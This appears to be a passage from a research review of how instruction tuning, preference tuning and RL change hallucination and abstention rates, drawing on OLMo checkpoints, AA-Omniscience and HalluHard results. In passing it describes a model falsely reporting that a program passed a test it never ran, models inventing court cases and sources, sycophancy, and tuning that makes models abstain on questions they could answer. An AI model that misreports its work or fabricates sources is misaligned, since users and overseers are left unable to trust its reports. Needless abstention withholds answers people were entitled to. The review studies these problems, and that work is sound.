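The share of supported claims in biographies rose by 15 points at the DPO stage, but refusals also rose, from 9 to 200. In the biographies the model did write, the average number of supported claims rose from 9.4 to 17.4, while unsupported claims hardly changed, from 21.3 to 20.7. The model most likely refused to write about the people it had the least information about and wrote at greater length about the rest. The RL stage added few refusals and reduced unsupported claims to 16.7 per written biography, which looks more like a change in how the model writes than in which people it writes about.

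On WildHalu, where the released models seldom refused, neither DPO nor RL made much difference. Recall Rewrite did better, with 82.7% of its claims supported, though it made fewer supported claims than the model after RL. On biographies, it scored between the DPO and RL checkpoints and refused far less often than either.

The training stages in this table differ in more than their algorithm. The released model's stages used different instructions from Open Assistant, and each stage had its own data, so the gain after DPO may come from the preference pairs rather than the algorithm. Each later checkpoint also contains the effects of the earlier stages. The RL stage rewarded answers to tasks that a program can verify, so it does not test a reward for factual accuracy. A gain on biographies also may not carry over to faithfulness. Zahraei and colleagues found that the DPO stage of OLMo 3 7B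 more than doubled the gap between documents that agree with the model's stored knowledge and documents that contradict it.

Recall Rewrite also doesn't match everything a full training process can do. Alibaba's finished model, Qwen 3 4B Instruct, declined 243 of the 500 biographies, and the Recall Rewrite version of Qwen 3 4B declined 252. But Alibaba's model made 6,100 supported claims, while the Recall Rewrite version made 2,561. Alibaba hasn't released the data or the intermediate checkpoints, so nobody outside the company can tell which training stage accounts for the difference.

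### Tests of the methods in combination

FLAME is the best evidence that the gains from factual instruction tuning and factual preference tuning can add to each other. Its baseline was ordinary instruction tuning followed by DPO on quality. Switching to factual instruction tuning raised the FActScore on biographies by 4.0 points, adding factual preference pairs raised it by 2.6, and doing both raised it by 5.6. On the factual instructions from AlpacaEval, the gains were 2.3 and 3.4 points separately and 7.1 together. However, FLAME's instruction tuning didn't help when Becker and colleagues tried it on a smaller model, so the combination may not help there either.

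Other combinations have worked less well. In the TruthfulQA test by Chaduvula and colleagues, instruction tuning followed by F-DPO reached 56.1%, slightly below the 58.5% for F-DPO alone. They chose factually correct answers for the instruction tuning but didn't check whether the model had already learned those facts. In their mathematics experiments, Damani and colleagues briefly instruction-tuned the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty before RLCR. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped considerably, possibly because the model had lost some of what it had learned earlier.

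Becker and colleagues did not test whether Recall Rewrite's gains would survive later preference tuning or RL aimed at factual accuracy, or add to the gains from that training. The order of these stages could matter, because RL can strengthen an abstention only if the model sometimes produces one. Chen and colleagues attribute part of their success to a starting model that could already express uncertainty. Ordinary instruction tuning can remove nearly all abstentions, whereas knowledge-aligned tuning creates them, including some on questions the model could answer. RL with a reward that favours right answers over abstentions might then correct these unnecessary abstentions.

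## What current commercial models show

Most people use chatbots that have gone through all of these training stages, and developers seldom release the intermediate checkpoints. Outside testers can still measure how often a finished model hallucinates. In late 2026, hallucination rates differ greatly among the leading models, largely because some abstain much more often than others.

### AA-Omniscience in November 2026

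Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The models answer expert-level questions from memory, without search or other tools. In October 2026 the company replaced the original question set with version 1.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, half as many as before, on 42 topics. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

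The published hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that are not correct, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean half of a model's answers are false.

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate at the start of November, 4%, followed by its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%. Carbon had the highest net score (right minus wrong answers, formerly called the Omniscience Index) at 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Fable 5.1 at 46.

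These figures are enough to estimate how often each model abstained. Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of the questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on 22%. That leaves 10% for abstentions and partial answers, and a hallucination rate of 22/32, or about 69%. For Carbon, the accuracy $a$ follows from the net score $n$ and the hallucination rate $h$:

$$a = \frac{n + h}{1 + h} = \frac{0.54 + 0.11}{1.11} \approx 0.59$$

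Argon was not among the top three by net score, so its net score was at most 46. By the same formula, its accuracy was at most about 48%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 48% | 2–4% | at least 50% | 4% |

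The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. Opus 5.5 answered 66% of the questions correctly at its second-highest setting. At its highest setting, its net score was 48. If its accuracy there was also about 66%, its hallucination rate was about 53%.

These differences appear between models of similar general ability. In September, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, office work and other skills. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon the same score. Yet Fable 5.1 attempted about nine in ten of the AA-Omniscience questions, while Argon fully answered at most about half.

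The choice between these models depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be to the user. Carbon gave about 9 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than Fable 5.1. By the break-even rule for refusal training, Carbon is the better choice for anyone who wants an answer only when it is more than about 35% likely to be right. Argon gave even fewer wrong answers than Carbon, but it also gave so many fewer right ones that its net score was lower.

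A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test, at 1%. A model can reach that rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, however many there are.

### The 4.2% reported for Gemini 4 Carbon

The press also reported a much lower hallucination rate for Carbon. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cites a version 1.1 result from 7 November and calls it the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis had listed Carbon at 11% a few days earlier.

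The most likely explanation is a mix-up with Argon, which had the lowest rate, at 4%, and whose accuracy could have been just above 45%. The figure may instead be a share of all questions, since Carbon answered roughly 4.6% of them wrong. The company could also have revised the result within the week. The 11% figure is safer because it comes from the organisation that ran the test and fits Carbon's net score.

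The same article has another denominator problem. It reports that xAI's Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex questions. In Artificial Analysis' own listing, 22% is the number of incorrect answers from one Grok 4.20 version divided by its total of incorrect, partial and missing answers, so the share of all questions it answered incorrectly must be lower.

Net scores cause similar confusion. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon had the best net score, but Argon had a lower hallucination rate.

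### How quickly the figures change

Google's models had the opposite problem a year earlier. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that only four of 40 models had a positive net score, with Gemini 3 Pro the highest at 13. It answered 53% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but its hallucination rate was 88%, so when it didn't answer correctly, it almost always gave a wrong answer instead of declining. At the time, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the strong position of Anthropic's models to their low hallucination rates.

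By November 2026 the two companies had switched positions. Google's models often declined to answer, while Anthropic's most accurate model guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer. The question set had changed in between, but that can hardly explain a drop from 88% to 4%. Developers can evidently change how often their models guess from one generation to the next. Model size seems to matter less, since The Decoder reported that accuracy rose with size but the hallucination rate did not.

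OpenAI made a similar change within a single generation. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose by 4 points, so Astra did not achieve the lower rate by giving fewer correct answers.

Suppose Sol was right on 50 of every 100 questions. It would then have been wrong on 46 and declined or partly answered 4. Astra would have been right on 54, wrong on about 23 and declined or partly answered about 23. Most of the fall in wrong answers would come from abstaining more, and only a small part from greater knowledge.

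Developers now have a commercial reason to make this change. In the current Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. With these weights, the test adds about 10.3 points to Carbon's total and 8.4 to Fable 5.1's, although Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly. That difference is considerable, because one or two points can separate the leading models. For a model with Carbon's results, an extra guess raises the total only if its chance of being right is above roughly 60%. A ranking by accuracy alone would reward every guess, the incentive OpenAI's researchers criticised.

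The results also go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) describes Neon, released on 18 November, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Neon scored one point higher than Carbon on the Intelligence Index, but lower than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### Long conversations that need sources

A model can easily decline a trivia-style question, but a lawyer who asks for precedents expects a detailed answer with references, which gives the model many more chances to invent something. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models on this kind of request with 950 multi-turn conversations in law, research, medicine and coding. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. That model has had several successors and belongs to an earlier generation than the models in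 the AA-Omniscience table.

The rates are high partly because a claim counts as a hallucination if either its reference fails the check, for instance because the cited judgment doesn't exist, or its content doesn't match the source. If 20% of claims had bad references and a quarter of the rest misstated their source, the hallucination rate would be 40%.

Errors also carry over from one turn to the next. If a model invents a court case in its first answer and the user asks what the judge decided, the second answer will contain new inventions about the case unless the model corrects itself. The researchers found that the hallucination rate depends on the position of the turn, the model's capacity, the amount of reasoning and the type of data. They designed the questions to be difficult, so the rates do not describe everyday use.

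Web search changes which mistakes remain. Without it, the model has to recall both the source and its contents, so most failures are factuality errors. With search, the model can find a real judgment and still attribute the wrong ruling to it, which is a faithfulness error. Search probably removes more of the invented references than of the misreadings, which would help explain why the rate remains so high. Training a model to abstain on trivia might not reduce misreadings at all, since avoiding them requires close attention to a text.

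### What developers claim

Developers publish their own hallucination figures, usually from internal tests that outsiders can't repeat. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. This count can fall just because answers get shorter, so the share of claims that are false may not have fallen.

Whether Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates less than Argon depends on the test. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Google reports that Carbon made roughly half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests. On AA-Omniscience, however, Carbon's hallucination rate was nearly three times Argon's. Both results can be correct. Google also says Carbon points out missing information and checks sources for discrepancies before it acts on unclear instructions. This behavior helps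 in a long coding task with files to consult, but it is little use when the model has to answer from memory.

Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* claims that Neon had the company's lowest fabrication rate yet in internal testing with Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Fabrication in a coding session might mean reporting that a program passed a test the model never ran. Instruction tuning on factually consistent answers to general questions could easily leave that behaviour unchanged.

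Developers also choose which comparisons to publish. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's documentation for that model, the blogger thezvi accepts that hallucinations are down. But he notes that the safety report compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always wins. He finds this clearest in the results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The choice of baseline would matter just as much for hallucination. By Artificial Analysis' count, a company could show progress by comparing Carbon with Gemini 3 Pro rather than with Argon.

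### Why the scores can't be credited to instruction tuning

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the instruction-tuning answers. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as Sol, so it may be a larger model. In coding tests by Artificial Analysis, it also used only a third as many tokens per task at the highest setting, so the amount of reasoning may differ too. Its training data, preference tuning and reinforcement learning may also have changed. Google's documentation doesn't make clear what changed in Argon. On thezvi's reading, the model card says little more than that Google used the usual kinds of data and typical methods.

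Some influences on hallucination rates have nothing to do with training. Adding web search cut Opus 4.5's rate on HalluHard by up to half, a relative change about as large as the one between Sol and Astra. The prompt also matters, since a model with a high rate on AA-Omniscience might just give less weight to the test's instruction to abstain when unsure.

Google announced Carbon about a month after Argon, and the two models abstain at very different rates. A month is short for a new round of pre-training, so the difference more likely came from a later stage of training. This is weak evidence, because Google may have developed the two models in parallel. Even if a later stage was responsible, it could have been instruction tuning, preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

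In the released checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, refusals to write a biography rose from 9 to 200 during preference tuning, which came after instruction tuning. Someone who saw only the finished model could have credited its caution to well-chosen instruction data. The opposite mistake is also possible. Careful instruction tuning could teach a model to abstain, and a later stage that rewards only right answers could undo that. Someone who saw only the finished model's score could then blame the instruction data for its guessing.

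### What a developer would have to publish

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged. OpenAI's 2022 comparison of GPT-3, the supervised model and InstructGPT was close to an ablation, but those models also differed in training passes and data.

For a current model, a developer would tune two copies of the base model, one on ordinary target answers and one on factual ones, keeping everything else the same. Both copies would then go through preference tuning and reinforcement learning with the same prompts, graders and rewards. These later stages would still differ somewhat, because each copy writes some of its own training answers.

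The developer would need to test both copies after every stage. Suppose the ordinary copy gives false answers to 40% of questions after instruction tuning and the factual copy to 30%. If both are at 12% after reinforcement learning, the factual answers helped at first but made no difference to the finished product. If the final figures are 12% and 8%, the benefit lasted. The developer couldn't distinguish these cases from a single score for the finished model.

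The results should include full counts of answers and claims, and should report closed questions and supplied documents separately. Both should be tested with search off and on, at the same reasoning setting. Repeating the tuning with different random seeds would show how much of a small gap is due to chance.

A developer might prefer to run all of this on a small model because running it on a leading model would be expensive, but the results may not hold for the large model it sells. FLAME's instruction tuning, for example, helped a large model but not a small one.
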